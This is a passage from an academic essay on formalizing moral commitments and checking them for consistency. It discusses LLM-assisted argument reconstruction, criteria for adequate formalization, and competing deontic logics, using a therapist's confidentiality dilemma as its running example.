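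Even that advantage comes partly from how it was measured. Both engines retry when a reconstruction is invalid, and GAAR's solver prompt also instructs the model to add any missing premise the proof requires. The corresponding instructions for the prompted models forbade adding or rewriting premises. Supplying missing premises is reasonable for an engine, since that is the purpose of reconstruction, but the 100% and the 80.8% come from different tests.

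The faithfulness scores have a similar complication, because GAAR's loop used a looser standard of faithfulness than the final comparison. The judge inside the loop had instructions to follow the principle of charity and prefer the strongest sensible reading of an ambiguous passage. In the final comparison, the instructions were to judge how well a version captures what the original says, including its gaps, and not to reward it for fixing the logic. A human expert agreed with about 89% of these comparisons, which supports the judge's reliability under the stricter instructions.

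When Ryu and colleagues removed the faithfulness judge from GAAR, the reduced engine won only 25.3% of decided comparisons against the full one. When they replaced the judge's three tests with a single general question about faithfulness, it won 38.2%. Dropping just one of the three tests made little difference, with win rates between 45.9% and 48.6%. So most of the benefit comes from having a detailed judge, and no single test is essential.

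When run on 3,175 arguments from debating handbooks, a debate website, a newspaper column and language models, GAAR produced reconstructions with an average of about eight premises. About 41% of the premises were implicit, and the share was 52% for arguments from the 2010 edition of one handbook. These figures partly reflect how many premises Claude Sonnet 4.5 added to the reconstructions. Still, a pipeline that formalizes only what people say will miss much of what their arguments rely on.

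### The premise that makes any argument valid

Many of the added premises have the same form. If an argument has premises p₁ to pₙ and conclusion c, GAAR's templates add a *connecting premise*:

(p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₙ) → c

Any argument becomes valid when we add the premise that if its existing premises are true, its conclusion is true. This works whatever the content of the sentences, for the same reason that w and w → d entail d. For example, "It is Tuesday, so I ought to tell her" becomes valid when we add "if it is Tuesday, I ought to tell her". Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) note in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* that this is a familiar objection in argumentation theory. Because every argument can be made valid this way, validity cannot distinguish a faithful reconstruction from an empty one.

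Adding the connecting premise p → c is still useful because it is the weakest addition that makes the argument valid. Any other premise q that entails c together with p also entails p → c by itself. For example, the therapist could not accept the strict rule about confidences and deny that this confidence ought to be kept. The conditional therefore states the assumption required for the argument to be valid in one sentence that people can examine. In one of GAAR's examples, an argument against compulsory vaccination appeals to a remark by the immunologist Anthony Fauci. The reconstruction includes the premise that if Fauci made the remark, compulsory vaccination should be rejected, which makes the appeal to authority easy to question.

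Ryu, Jang and colleagues observed that the conditionals in their reviews were often trivially true, and they gave such premises no weight in one of their scores. In moral arguments, however, people often disagree about the conditional. Most people would grant that the patient spoke in confidence, but they may disagree about whether that obliges the therapist to stay silent.

For a consistency check, a bare connecting premise can be too weak. One handbook argument in GAAR's data is that the exploitation and torture of innocent animals in experiments is "wrong on principle". The reconstruction turns this into a conditional about vivisection alone. If the same speaker defends factory farming, a solver will find no conflict, because the formulas omit the principle the speaker invoked.

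A connecting premise can also be too strong, because it allows no exceptions. Suppose the therapist offers two reasons on different occasions: "He told me in confidence, so I ought not to disclose it" and "She is in serious danger, so I ought to warn her." Let s stand for "he told me in confidence" and g for "she is in serious danger". The connecting premises are then s → O ¬d and g → O w. Both s and g are true, so the therapist ought not to disclose and ought to warn. Together with B1 in the form O(w → d), these obligations are inconsistent in standard deontic logic. But the therapist may have meant only that confidentiality is a strong reason, which a threat to someone's life can outweigh, in which case the contradiction comes from the reconstruction.

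Restricting which conditionals an analyst may add can limit the damage. Pastor and Oostdijk asked annotators to find unstated premises in tweets about immigration and COVID-19. Annotators had to name a recognized pattern of argument, such as a move from "this action is wrong" and "this person did it" to "this person should be condemned", and could add only the conditional that expresses the pattern. Checking validity then shows whether a step is missing, while the pattern limits the content of the added premise. Even so, annotators agreed only moderately on whether a tweet left part of an argument unstated, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.516, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

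Another approach is to have a language model write the missing premises. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, gave a model pairs of sentences from short argumentative texts, told it whether one supported or contradicted the other, and had it write the steps in between. For the claim that landfills are a bad way to handle trash because they smell, it added that odour is a negative environmental impact. A separate parser turned the sentences into formulas, and a solver tested whether the relation held. On 420 pairs, a third of them unrelated, accuracy was 42.6% without added premises, 51.2% with one and 55.5% with four. Guessing would give about 33%. Although the model had been given the right answer, its premises often failed to produce a proof. The landfill example suggests one reason, since the added premise is sensible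 but a proof still needs a further step from a negative impact to a bad way of handling trash.

Betz and Richardson point out that their system cannot check an added premise against the author's wider convictions. Someone examining their own commitments can do this directly. A pipeline could prompt the therapist to consider whether the conditional "if he told me in confidence, I ought not to tell her" would still hold if the patient agreed to disclosure, or if someone's life were at risk. If the therapist answers no in either case, the strict conditional is not one of their commitments, and the pipeline should not formalize it as one.

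## When a formula says what the sentence says

Even when we know the therapist holds a principle, several formulas for it may be plausible. Suppose the therapist promises every patient silence and gives that promise as the reason for C1. The principle behind this reason is "one ought to keep promises". Philosophers of logic have proposed criteria for judging whether a formula adequately renders such a sentence. The main proposals come from Ulrich Blau in the 1970s and, more recently, from Georg Brun and from Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda.

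### Three formulas for one principle

The principle covers everyone and every promise, but applying it to a single promise keeps the formulas short. As before, d stands for "the therapist discloses what the patient said". The new letter m stands for "the therapist has promised not to disclose it".

| Name | Formula | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | m → ¬d | If the therapist promised, the therapist does not disclose. |
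| Narrow | m → O ¬d | If the therapist promised, it ought to be that the therapist does not disclose. |
| Wide | O(m → ¬d) | It ought to be that, if the therapist promised, the therapist does not disclose. |

"Narrow" and "wide" describe how much of the formula falls under O. The narrow formula creates an obligation only if the therapist actually promised. The wide formula is true if no ideal situation contains both the promise and a disclosure, whatever the therapist has actually done.

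### Sameness of truth conditions

Brun (2023), in *Logical Forms*, gives the most direct criterion: a formalization is correct if it has the same truth conditions as the sentence when one reads its symbols according to the key. One applies this criterion by looking for a situation in which the sentence and the formula differ in truth value.

Suppose the therapist promised silence and then disclosed the secret. The principle is still true, because breaking a promise doesn't abolish the duty to keep it, but the plain formula is false, so it fails as a translation. Now suppose the therapist has promised nothing and lives in a society where promises create no duties. The principle is false there, but the narrow formula is true, because a conditional with a false first part is always true. The wide formula can be false there, as it should be, since an ideal situation in that society may include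 both a promise and a disclosure.

The second comparison is less secure than the first. Many people think the duty to keep promises holds in every possible society, so they would refuse to call the principle false in any of them. If a principle is never false, the criterion can't distinguish formulas that differ only in situations where the principle would be false.

It also needs a careful key. If the key had a letter for "the therapist keeps the promise" instead of d, some assignments would make that letter true and m false, so the therapist would keep a promise that was never made. Blau and Brun ignore such impossible assignments when they compare truth conditions. Baumgartner and Lampert (2008), in *Adequate formalization*, object that this changes the logic, because a formula's meaning in propositional logic depends on all its assignments. A solver also allows all of them unless a further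 formula excludes the impossible ones. The letters m and d avoid the problem, since a therapist can stay silent without having promised to.

### Accepted and rejected inferences

Peregrin and Svoboda (2013), in *Criteria for logical formalization*, argue that inferences are a better basis than truth conditions for judging a formalization. In a 2017 book they state two principles, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller adopt. *Reliability* requires that whenever a formula helps to make an argument form valid, all clear instances of that form in ordinary language are intuitively correct arguments. *Ambitiousness* ranks a formula higher the more correct arguments it makes valid, counting only arguments within the intended scope of the logic. Blau and Brun use criteria close to reliability.

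The table applies both principles to the promise formulas, using standard deontic logic. "P" stands for the principle that one ought to keep promises.

| Inference | Do people accept it? | Plain | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, and the therapist promised silence. So the therapist ought not to disclose. | Yes | Invalid | Valid | Invalid |
| P. So one ought not to promise silence and then disclose. | Yes | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |
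| P, and the therapist promised silence. So the therapist does not disclose. | No | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |
| The therapist has promised nothing. So P. | No | Valid | Valid | Invalid |
| One ought not to promise silence. So P. | No | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |

The plain formula gives the wrong result for four of the five inferences. The third is the most damaging because it goes from the therapist having a duty to the therapist fulfilling it.

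The wide formula fails on the first inference because the ideal situations may contain no promise, in which case the formula doesn't forbid disclosure in them. The narrow formula fails on the second because it has no effect unless the therapist has actually promised. The fourth and fifth inferences are mistakes caused by →, which makes a conditional true whenever its first part is false. Logicians often tolerate such results, such as counting "all unicorns are white" as true because there are no unicorns.

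Joining the narrow and wide formulas with ∧ gives the right answer in all five rows. But it still makes another bad inference valid: "The therapist has promised nothing and ought not to promise. So one ought to keep promises." Every formula has infinitely many consequences, so, as Baumgartner and Lampert point out, testing inferences can show that a formula is wrong but can't prove it right.

### Grammar, detail and uniform treatment

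These two criteria also allow some formulas that defeat the purpose of formalizing. Baumgartner and Lampert describe a trick that Blau called unscrupulous formalizing. The argument "Cameron is a mother, therefore Cameron is a woman" becomes valid if we write the premise as "Cameron is a mother and Cameron is a woman". The longer premise has the same truth conditions, since every mother is a woman, but the proof now only repeats part of the premise. Similarly, someone who thinks murder is wrong by definition could write "he murdered her" as "he killed her and this was wrong". The conclusion that he acted wrongly would then follow without any moral principle on the list.

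Surface rules are meant to prevent this by keeping the formula close to the sentence's grammar. One such rule requires every logical symbol in the formula to correspond to something in the sentence. Another forbids the key from introducing expressions that the sentence doesn't contain. The plain formula matches the grammar poorly because it has nothing for "ought". The wide formula is closest to the English, in which "ought" governs the whole phrase "keep promises". The joint formula has two Os for one "ought".

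Baumgartner and Lampert show that these rules can't be strict. "Men are mortal" contains neither "all" nor "if", yet its usual formula has a symbol for each. At most, the rules help to choose between formulas that are equally good in other ways. Grammar is therefore weak evidence for the wide formula.

A formula also needs enough detail. A single letter for "one ought to keep promises" is always correct, but it has no useful consequences. Brun cites W. V. Quine's advice to show only as much logical structure as the inquiry needs. Some writers demand more and require the formula to make every formally valid inference involving the sentence valid. Brun rejects this as unnecessary, since a rougher formula is enough if the conclusion can be proved with it.

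Brun also explains why one valid formalization can establish that an argument is valid, even if others are invalid. Adding detail to a valid formalization keeps it valid, whereas an invalid one may just lack the detail that makes the argument valid. A contradiction between adequate formulas therefore remains however much detail is added. But formulas that are satisfiable together may become contradictory when they are made more precise, so the therapist should treat a "satisfiable" verdict as provisional.

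Finally, similar sentences should get similar formulas. Brun calls this systematicity, and it matters a great deal in the therapist's case. "One ought to warn a person in serious danger" has much the same form as the promise principle. As before, g stands for "she is in serious danger" and w for "the therapist warns her". The narrow version of the warning principle is g → O w, and the wide version is O(g → w). Suppose that m and g are both true, and that B1 has the form O(w → d).

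If both principles are narrow, they have the same form as the connecting premises in the previous section and lead to the same contradiction in standard deontic logic. If either principle is wide, the set is consistent. For instance, if the warning principle is wide, she can be in no danger in the ideal situations, so nobody needs to warn her. A language model that formalizes each sentence separately could make one principle narrow and the other wide, which would remove the conflict without anyone deciding to remove it.

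### The circularity objection

Baumgartner and Lampert also object that the inferential test is circular. To test a formula for one sentence, we look at what follows from it and ask whether the corresponding sentence follows too. This assumes we have the right formula for the second sentence, but testing that formula depends on others, including the one we started with. In the table, the wide formula fails on the first inference only if O ¬d is the right formula for "the therapist ought not to disclose". Someone who prefers the wide formula could claim that this conclusion also means O(m → ¬d), which would make the inference valid.

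People formalize arguments to find out whether they are valid. But if they choose the formulas based on their opinions about which arguments are valid, the formal result seems only to repeat those opinions. Baumgartner and Lampert accept much of this objection, and conclude that people cannot use logic to judge informal arguments, only to make their structure clear.

Peregrin and Svoboda reply that we should adjust formulas and judgements to each other, as in Goodman's account of reflective equilibrium. We must reject a formula that makes an obviously bad argument valid, but a formula that has passed many tests can give us a reason to abandon a less certain judgement. Brun's *Reconstructing Arguments* extends this to the whole process, in which reconstructing arguments, formalizing them and developing a theory of valid inference all influence each other.

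I find this reply convincing where people are surer of some judgements than of others. Nearly everyone rejects the inference from "the therapist promised" to "the therapist does not disclose", and that is enough to rule out the plain formula. Few people have a settled view on whether ten commitments and their bridge premises are consistent. They can therefore choose a formula by checking it against short, obvious inferences, then use it to learn something new about the longer list.

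Reinmuth's *Holistic Inferential Criteria of Adequate Formalization* (2020) raises a narrower difficulty. The criteria of Brun and of Peregrin and Svoboda apply to single formulas, although the reply concerns groups of formulas. They therefore let someone give two equivalent sentences the same formula, which makes the proof of their equivalence trivial. Reinmuth proposes criteria that apply to several formulas at once.

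Mutual adjustment carries a further risk for moral commitments, because a therapist who dislikes a contradiction can remove it by changing one principle from narrow to wide scope. If this counts as adjusting the formula, the therapist never has to accept a contradiction. One safeguard is to settle the formulas before running the consistency check, and to change a formula afterwards only if it validates another inference that the therapist rejects for independent reasons.

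### Automating the adjustment

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call their version of this process *computational hermeneutics*, after the study of interpretation. They start from the idea that we understand a text through its parts and each part through the whole. Their two-layer method therefore rates a formula by how it performs in complete arguments.

In the first layer, the analyst looks for formulas that make each argument in a text logically correct. The argument must be valid, its premises must be consistent, its conclusion must not be one of the premises, and every premise should be needed. In the second layer, the analyst looks at the arguments together. If the author uses one argument to attack or support another, the chosen formulas should make that attack or support work. The analyst works on both layers in parallel, and formulas that do well become fixed assumptions about what the terms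 mean.

Suppose the therapist's supervisor argues, "You promised silence, so you ought not to disclose", and a colleague answers, "She is in serious danger, so you ought to warn her." The first layer supports narrow formulas because wide ones make both arguments invalid. The second layer also supports them because, together with O(w → d), they make the two conclusions incompatible, so the colleague's argument is an objection to the supervisor's.

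Fuenmayor and Benzmüller tried the method on the philosopher E. J. Lowe's argument for the existence of God. They went through seven series of revisions in Isabelle/HOL, varying the premises, the definitions and the logic. In the first version the main conclusion did not follow, and a model finder produced a counterexample. They reached a valid version in the second series but kept revising until they had a simpler argument that also satisfied them philosophically. By then some formulas had become definitions of terms like "contingent" and "necessary", and others remained premises.

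In *Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2020) later applied the approach to part of a debate about the ethics of climate engineering. They also recalled that in their earlier study of Gödel's argument for the existence of God, they had first treated each argument as an unanalysed unit and checked the network of arguments for consistency. Some of those results changed once they filled in the formulas inside each unit.

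Computers have mostly been used to check formulas. In the Lowe study, people proposed each new formula and decided when to stop. The 2019 paper describes a "hermeneutic engine" that would take over more of this work, but only as a design. The hardest step in that design was coming up with better formulas and missing premises. Language models can now propose candidates, as the engines in the previous section do.

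The method has a serious limitation as a test of someone's commitments. Following the principle of charity, it assumes that the arguments are valid and play the roles the author intended, which is sensible for understanding a text. But in the therapist's example, the method favored the narrow formulas partly because they produced the conflict that the colleague had in mind. When a solver then reports that the commitments are inconsistent, that result was partly assumed from the start. The finding is more informative if the inferences used to choose the formulas are independent of the conflict being tested.

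### Testing a formalization of Kant

The philosophical literature on a theory can guide its formalization. In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) formalized Kant's Formula of Universal Law, the rule that one should act only on principles that everyone could act on. Singh used a *dyadic deontic logic*, which has an operator for "A is obligatory in circumstances B", and represented a principle of action, or *maxim*, as a circumstance, an act and a goal, as in "when short of money, falsely promise to repay a loan in order to get easy money". The formalization forbids any maxim that would fail to achieve its goal if everyone followed it.

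Singh then wrote eight tests based on moral intuition and the literature on Kant, and used Isabelle to prove or refute each one. The table compares the results with those for the base logic alone and for an earlier formalization by Moshe Kroy.

| Test | Base logic | Kroy | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule adds something to the base logic | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| An obligation for one person holds for everyone | Fail | Pass | Pass |
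| Obligations never contradict each other | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Two separate obligations amount to one obligation to do both | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Acts that not everyone could perform are forbidden | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| The formalization represents maxims | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| It can forbid acts that depend on a convention, such as false promising | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| It can forbid natural acts, such as killing | Fail | Fail | Pass |

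Writing the tests down makes the standard explicit and lets other people dispute individual tests. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Singh checked the formalization against the tests while developing it. The third test is controversial. Someone who believes that the therapist faces a real dilemma, with a duty on each side, would not want a formalization that rules out such a dilemma.

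Singh also found a problem that the literature had not discussed. The rule becomes inconsistent if it applies to empty maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast". The final version therefore covers only *well-formed* maxims, whose circumstances do not already contain the act or the goal.

Passing a test suite does not guarantee that a formula matches the sentence it translates, as the formula for "well-formed" shows. Let C mean that the circumstances hold, A that the agent performs the act and G that the goal is achieved. The printed definition requires ¬(C → A) and ¬(C → G) in every possible situation. If → has its ordinary meaning, ¬(C → A) is true only when C is true and A is false. A maxim is then well-formed only if its circumstances always hold and the agent never performs the act, which is much stronger than the explanation in words.

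Singh defines following a maxim as performing the act whenever the circumstances hold, so on this reading the agent never follows a well-formed maxim. The condition "if everyone followed it, it would fail" is then true of every such maxim, because its first part is always false, and the rule forbids them all. None of the eight tests would catch this, since none requires any act to be permissible. Singh separately proves that joking is permissible, but that proof assumes a well-formed maxim, and on this reading the same assumption also makes joking forbidden. This is the same problem with → that appeared in the promise table, and a test that some harmless act stays permitted could have exposed it.

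### When two different formulas pass

Sometimes two formulas that are not equivalent do equally well on truth conditions and grammar. Brun's standard example, which he discusses at length in *Adequate Formalization and De Morgan's Argument*, is the inference from "every horse is an animal" to "every head of a horse is a head of an animal". Let Hy mean that y is a horse, Jy that y is an animal, and Ixy that x is a head of y. The symbol ∃ means "there is". Two candidates for the conclusion are:

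- Standard: ∀x (∃y (Hy ∧ Ixy) → ∃y (Jy ∧ Ixy))
- Rival: ∀x ∀y ((Hy ∧ Ixy) → (Jy ∧ Ixy))

The standard formula means that the head of any horse is the head of some animal. The rival formula adds that this animal is the horse itself. The two could differ in truth value only if some horse were not an animal but shared its head with one. It makes no sense to ask whether the English sentence would be true in that case, so truth conditions can't decide between the formulas.

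Brun uses a rule about detail to choose between the standard formula and its rival. A rough formula, such as ∀x (Fx → Gx), becomes more detailed when its simple symbols are replaced with more complex expressions. If two formulas are adequate for the same unambiguous sentence, they must be notational variants, one must be a more detailed version of the other, or both must have a common, more detailed version. Replacing F and G can produce the standard formula but not the rival, which begins with two ∀s. So if the rough formula is adequate, the rival is not.

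Baumgartner and Lampert answered with a formula that is equivalent to the rival formula and does fit the rough one. It means "every horse with a head is an animal with a head". Brun replied by applying the same replacement to a similar sentence. It turns the false sentence "every head of a horse is a horse" into "every horse with a head is a horse", which is a logical truth.

If "one ought to keep promises" has a single meaning, Brun's rule implies that at most one of the narrow and wide formulas is adequate. However much detail we add, the narrow formula remains a conditional and the wide one remains an O statement, so they have no common, more detailed version. The rule doesn't determine which of them to reject. If the sentence is ambiguous, the rule doesn't apply, and each formula may be right for one reading.

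A pipeline can run the solver on both formulas and report any difference in the verdict. Brun calls the view that validity is always relative to a chosen formalization desperate, because we would still have to decide which formalization to trust. But people checking their own commitments can answer that question themselves. The pipeline could ask the therapist, "Now that you have promised, do you have a duty to stay silent, or only a duty not to make promises that you then break?" A therapist who chooses the first answer, and gives the matching answer about warning people in danger, has two narrow principles, which conflict in standard deontic logic.

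## Which logic: when two commitments count as contradictory

On the narrow reading, a therapist who has promised silence and whose patient threatens a woman has a duty not to disclose the secret (O ¬d) and a duty to warn her (O w). In standard deontic logic (SDL), these duties contradict each other if warning her requires disclosing the secret. Other target logics give different results for the same formulas because they differ on a few principles about "ought" that philosophers have argued about since the 1960s.

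### Standard deontic logic

The language of SDL is propositional logic plus the operator O, which can stand in front of any formula. "p is permitted" is short for ¬O ¬p. SDL adds two axioms to the laws of propositional logic:

- K: O(p → q) → (O p → O q). If it ought to be that q holds if p does, and p ought to be the case, then q ought to be the case.
- D: O p → ¬O ¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

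SDL also has a rule that anything provable ought to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes this rule as mainly a convenience. The rule yields only trivial duties, such as a duty to either warn her or not warn her.

LogiKEy uses a possible-worlds reading, in which O p means that p holds in every ideal world. SDL requires at least one ideal world. This makes D true, because if O p and O ¬p both held, p and ¬p would both be true in that world, which is impossible.

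We need one more symbol, □, to state the bridge premise B1. The formula □p says that p holds in every possible world, or every course of events still open to the people involved. Every ideal world is possible, so □p implies O p. We write B1 as □(w → d), which means that the therapist cannot warn her without disclosing. This is stronger than w → d, which describes only what actually happens and, as an earlier section showed, produces no contradiction in SDL.

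Unconditional duties O p₁, …, O pₙ, where no pᵢ contains a further O, are consistent in SDL exactly when their contents p₁, …, pₙ can all be true in one world. If the duties have a model, that model contains an ideal world, and all the contents are true there. Conversely, if all the contents are true in some world, we get a model by making it the only ideal world. Any fact of the form □q must also hold in the ideal world, so we add q to the contents before testing. Ordinary facts need only be consistent with each other and with every such q, because the actual world does not have to be ideal.

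A checker can therefore handle such a list without a special prover, by removing the Os and the boxes and giving the result to a SAT solver. Each permission needs an extra run, because the permitted act has to occur in some ideal world where every obligation is also met. If the therapist accepts O ¬d but also thinks it permissible to tell a supervisor, and telling a supervisor is a disclosure, that run will produce a contradiction.

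The contents of the therapist's full list are ¬d, w, l, ¬x, w → d and l → d. These are the six formulas of the plain translation in the first section, and they have no model. In the plain translation this meant only that no therapist could fulfil every duty, but in SDL it means that the commitments contradict each other.

### One conflict in four systems

The table shows what happens to O ¬d, O w and □(w → d) in four systems. The last column covers a therapist who breaks a duty of silence.

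| System | The three formulas | What follows about unrelated acts | O ¬d together with d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties read as facts | Contradictory | Everything | Contradictory |
| SDL | Contradictory | Everything | Consistent |
| K without D | Consistent | Every act is obligatory | Consistent |
| No agglomeration, no D | Consistent | Nothing | Consistent |

**Duties read as facts.** In the plain translation from the first section, C1 contradicts C2, B1 and even the fact of a disclosure. Breaking a duty to bring about p makes ¬p true, so every broken duty causes a contradiction. A checker using this translation would report every admission of wrongdoing as an inconsistency in the person's principles. Ernst Mally's 1926 system, the first symbolic deontic logic, had a similar defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic*, it implied that something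 ought to be the case exactly when it is the case.

**SDL.** The contradiction takes seven lines:

1. O w (this is C2)
2. □(w → d) (this is B1)
3. O(w → d), from line 2
4. O w → O d, from line 3 by K
5. O d, from lines 1 and 4
6. ¬O ¬d, from line 5 by D
7. O ¬d (this is C1), which contradicts line 6

**K without D.** The derivation now stops at line 5, so O d and O ¬d can both be true without contradiction. But K also lets us combine them into O(d ∧ ¬d), a duty to do the impossible. Since a contradiction entails every formula, O q then follows for any q. For example, the therapist ought to burn down the clinic and also ought not to. Logicians call this *deontic explosion*. A solver will still return "satisfiable" for the three formulas, and a user who sees only that result will conclude that the commitments are consistent. To detect the problem, the pipeline must also check whether O(d ∧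 ¬d) follows.

**No agglomeration.** *Agglomeration* is the step from O p and O q to O(p ∧ q). Lou Goble's *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I* (2003) separates it from *inheritance*, the rule that if p entails q, then O p entails O q. Together, these two principles can replace axiom K. Goble points out that a logic that keeps inheritance and ordinary propositional logic must give up both D and agglomeration to allow conflicting duties without explosion. He calls the resulting logic P.

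Goble's semantics ranks worlds as better or worse. O p is true when p holds in some world and also in every world that is at least as good as that one. Here is a model of the therapist's case with two worlds:

- In the silent world, the therapist neither warns her nor discloses anything.
- In the warning world, the therapist does both.

Suppose neither world is at least as good as the other. Then O ¬d is true because of the silent world, since no other world is as good as it. The warning world likewise makes O w and O d true. B1 holds in both worlds. The therapist doesn't burn down the clinic in either world, so there is no duty to do so. The pair O d and O ¬d still represents the conflict, but nothing makes O(d ∧ ¬d) true.

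Goble also proves that if any two worlds must be comparable, the same semantics yields exactly SDL. The conflict then disappears. If the silent world is at least as good as the warning world, O w is false, because w fails in a world as good as the one that supported O w. If the warning world is at least as good, O ¬d is false for the same reason. If they tie, both duties are false and only a duty to do one or the other remains. So someone who thinks that a patient's trust and a woman's safety cannot be ranked against each other, even as equals, has a reason to doubt SDL.

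### What it costs to give up agglomeration

People rely on agglomeration in ordinary reasoning. *Prima Facie Norms, Normative Conflicts, and Dilemmas* (Goble 2013) discusses an example from the philosopher John Horty. Smith ought either to fight in the army or to perform alternative national service. Smith ought not to fight. It seems to follow that Smith ought to perform alternative service. Proving this requires combining the two duties, so the conclusion does not follow in P, even though the duties do not conflict.

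A conflict can also go undetected in P. If the pipeline writes B1 as O(w → d) instead of □(w → d), B1 becomes another duty, and P cannot combine it with O w to derive O d, so the pair that revealed the conflict never appears. The same happens if the therapist ought to see one patient today, ought to see another, and ought not to see both. Any two of these duties can be fulfilled together, so no single act is both obligatory and forbidden. A list of unconditional duties is inconsistent in P only if one of them is impossible by itself. A checker built on P should therefore also run the one-world test from SDL.

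Bas van Fraassen proposed a compromise called *consistent aggregation*, which combines two duties only if their contents are consistent with each other. This restores Smith's inference, but van der Torre and Tan discuss a paradox, named after van Fraassen, that arises for such rules. The therapist has the duties O d and O ¬d. By inheritance, O d gives O(d ∨ q) for any q, including "the therapist burns down the clinic". Since d ∨ q is consistent with ¬d, the rule allows us to combine them, and the result entails O q, so the therapist again ought to burn down the clinic.

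A checker can avoid this because it has the person's original list. It can allow combinations of commitments on the list and block combinations of weaker formulas derived from them. O d is not on the therapist's list, so the derivation cannot start. The checker still allows Smith's inference, because both premises are on Smith's list.

Another option is to reject inheritance, a rule with well-known problems. The therapist can warn the woman of a danger only if she is in danger, so □(w → g) holds, where g again stands for "she is in serious danger". Inheritance takes us from O w to O g, "it ought to be that she is in serious danger". If the therapist also believes that the woman ought not to be in danger, SDL yields a contradiction between two views that any decent person holds. This is a version of the Good Samaritan paradox, in which the duty to help a robbery victim seems to imply that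 the robbery ought to have happened.

Without inheritance, line 5 of the SDL derivation fails, because O d no longer follows from O w and B1. But we need inheritance in many other cases. As Prakken and Sergot observe, someone who is told not to kill must be able to infer that they ought not to kill by strangling. Other logicians blame the paradox on using an unconditional O to express a conditional duty. The duty to warn her exists only because something has already gone wrong, and dyadic deontic logics, which the next section covers, are designed for such duties.

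### The dispute over moral dilemmas

Axiom D makes conflicting duties logically impossible, yet they seem common, as Goble notes in *Normative Conflicts and The Logic of 'Ought'* (2009). For example, people make incompatible promises to different friends. The classic arguments that such conflicts can be real are Bernard Williams's "Ethical Consistency" (1965) and van Fraassen's "Values and the Heart's Command" (1973).

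The hardest case for D comes from the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus. Twins are in danger of dying, and someone can save either one but not both. Both duties would come from the same principle and the twins' needs are equal, so nobody can explain the conflict away by distinguishing legal from moral duties or by finding that one duty is weightier. Any reason to think the rescuer ought to save the first twin is equally a reason to think the same of the second, so it seems that either both duties exist or neither does. Goble remarks that if neither does, the rescuer might as well save no one.

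The usual reply is that the rescuer has one duty, to save one twin or the other. That explains why going home is wrong, but it is less clear that it explains how the rescuer stands towards the twin who dies. Williams emphasized the regret people feel about an "ought" they could not act on. He thought that theories which simply cancel this "ought" fail to account for the regret, and he preferred to give up agglomeration. Still, regret is not conclusive, since a person can deeply regret a death without having broken any duty.

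The best argument on the other side is that if "ought" expresses the verdict after weighing everything, it has to pick out something the person can do. A therapist who asks what they ought to do and hears "disclose, and do not disclose" has received no answer. The argument can also be made deductively. If the therapist ought to warn and ought to keep silent, then by agglomeration the therapist ought to do both. But the therapist cannot do both, and nobody ought to do what they cannot do, so at least one of the two duties does not exist.

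Those who accept this argument can still explain why conflicts seem so common. In 1930 W. D. Ross distinguished *prima facie* duties, which hold unless something weightier opposes them, from what a person ought to do all things considered. Suppose someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose comes across the victims of a serious accident. The promise and the accident each create a prima facie duty, but all things considered the person ought to help the victims. Goble writes the two kinds of "ought" as separate operators. Prima facie duties can conflict, while D and agglomeration hold for what a person ought to do all things considered.

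Labelling duties by their source works less well. If we write C3 with an operator for legal duty and C1 with one for moral duty, a legal duty to disclose is consistent with a moral duty not to. But suppose Smith's first premise comes from the law and the second from Smith's conscience. Neither the law nor conscience alone requires Smith to perform alternative service, so the conclusion holds under neither operator. To derive it, we need an "ought" that takes all sources into account, and the conflict between C1 and C3 can reappear there.

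The argument from "ought implies can" also has a weak point. A debtor who has gambled away all his money still owes the ten dollars he can no longer repay, yet SDL with □ makes "he ought to repay it, and he cannot" a contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's supplement, Richmond Thomason suggested that we use "ought" both when we deliberate, considering only what is still possible, and when we judge, where we may compare the present with options that the person has since thrown away. A pipeline that checks judgements about past conduct should therefore not put □ in front of an inability that the person caused.

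The two positions lead to different reports for the therapist:

| Checker | Report on C1, C2 and B1 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Allows dilemmas | Consistent, but the therapist cannot fulfil both duties | It would accept "disclose" and "do not disclose" as final verdicts on the same case |
| SDL for every "ought" | Contradictory, so the therapist must revise something | The therapist may have meant C1 and C2 only as prima facie duties |
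| Separate operators | No contradiction between the principles, but conflicting verdicts are contradictory | Someone must decide which "ought" each sentence contains |

All three reports rest on the same SAT solver run, which shows that no single course of action satisfies both commitments. Whether that counts as a contradiction depends on the logic. A cautious pipeline can report the shared finding first and call commitments "contradictory" only if the person confirms them as all-things-considered verdicts. C1 to C4 are general principles, which most people would hold as prima facie duties. But "I ought not to tell her, whatever the danger" is a verdict, so the therapist can't consistently also hold that, all things considered, she ought to be told.

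The separate-operator checker still cannot derive a verdict from prima facie duties. Prakken and Sergot favour keeping D and placing SDL inside a logic with exceptions, where a weightier duty can defeat a lighter one. A later section covers these logics.

### Comparing logics by experiment

*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) tests how the choice of logic affects a pipeline. It introduces a dataset called BENR (Bioethical Explanations and Normative Reasoning), which has 103 short cases, each with premises, a hypothesis and an explanation of why the hypothesis follows. In 47 cases the reasoning is typical of medical ethics, and the other 56 cover ordinary logic, common sense, default assumptions, and the relations between notions such as obligation and permission.

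A language model translated each case into first-order logic, KD (which is SDL) or one of two dyadic deontic logics, all defined inside higher-order logic using the method of Benzmüller and colleagues. Isabelle then tried to prove the hypothesis from the premises and the explanation. If the proof failed, the model could revise the explanation, up to three times. The models were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1, which were no longer new when the paper appeared.

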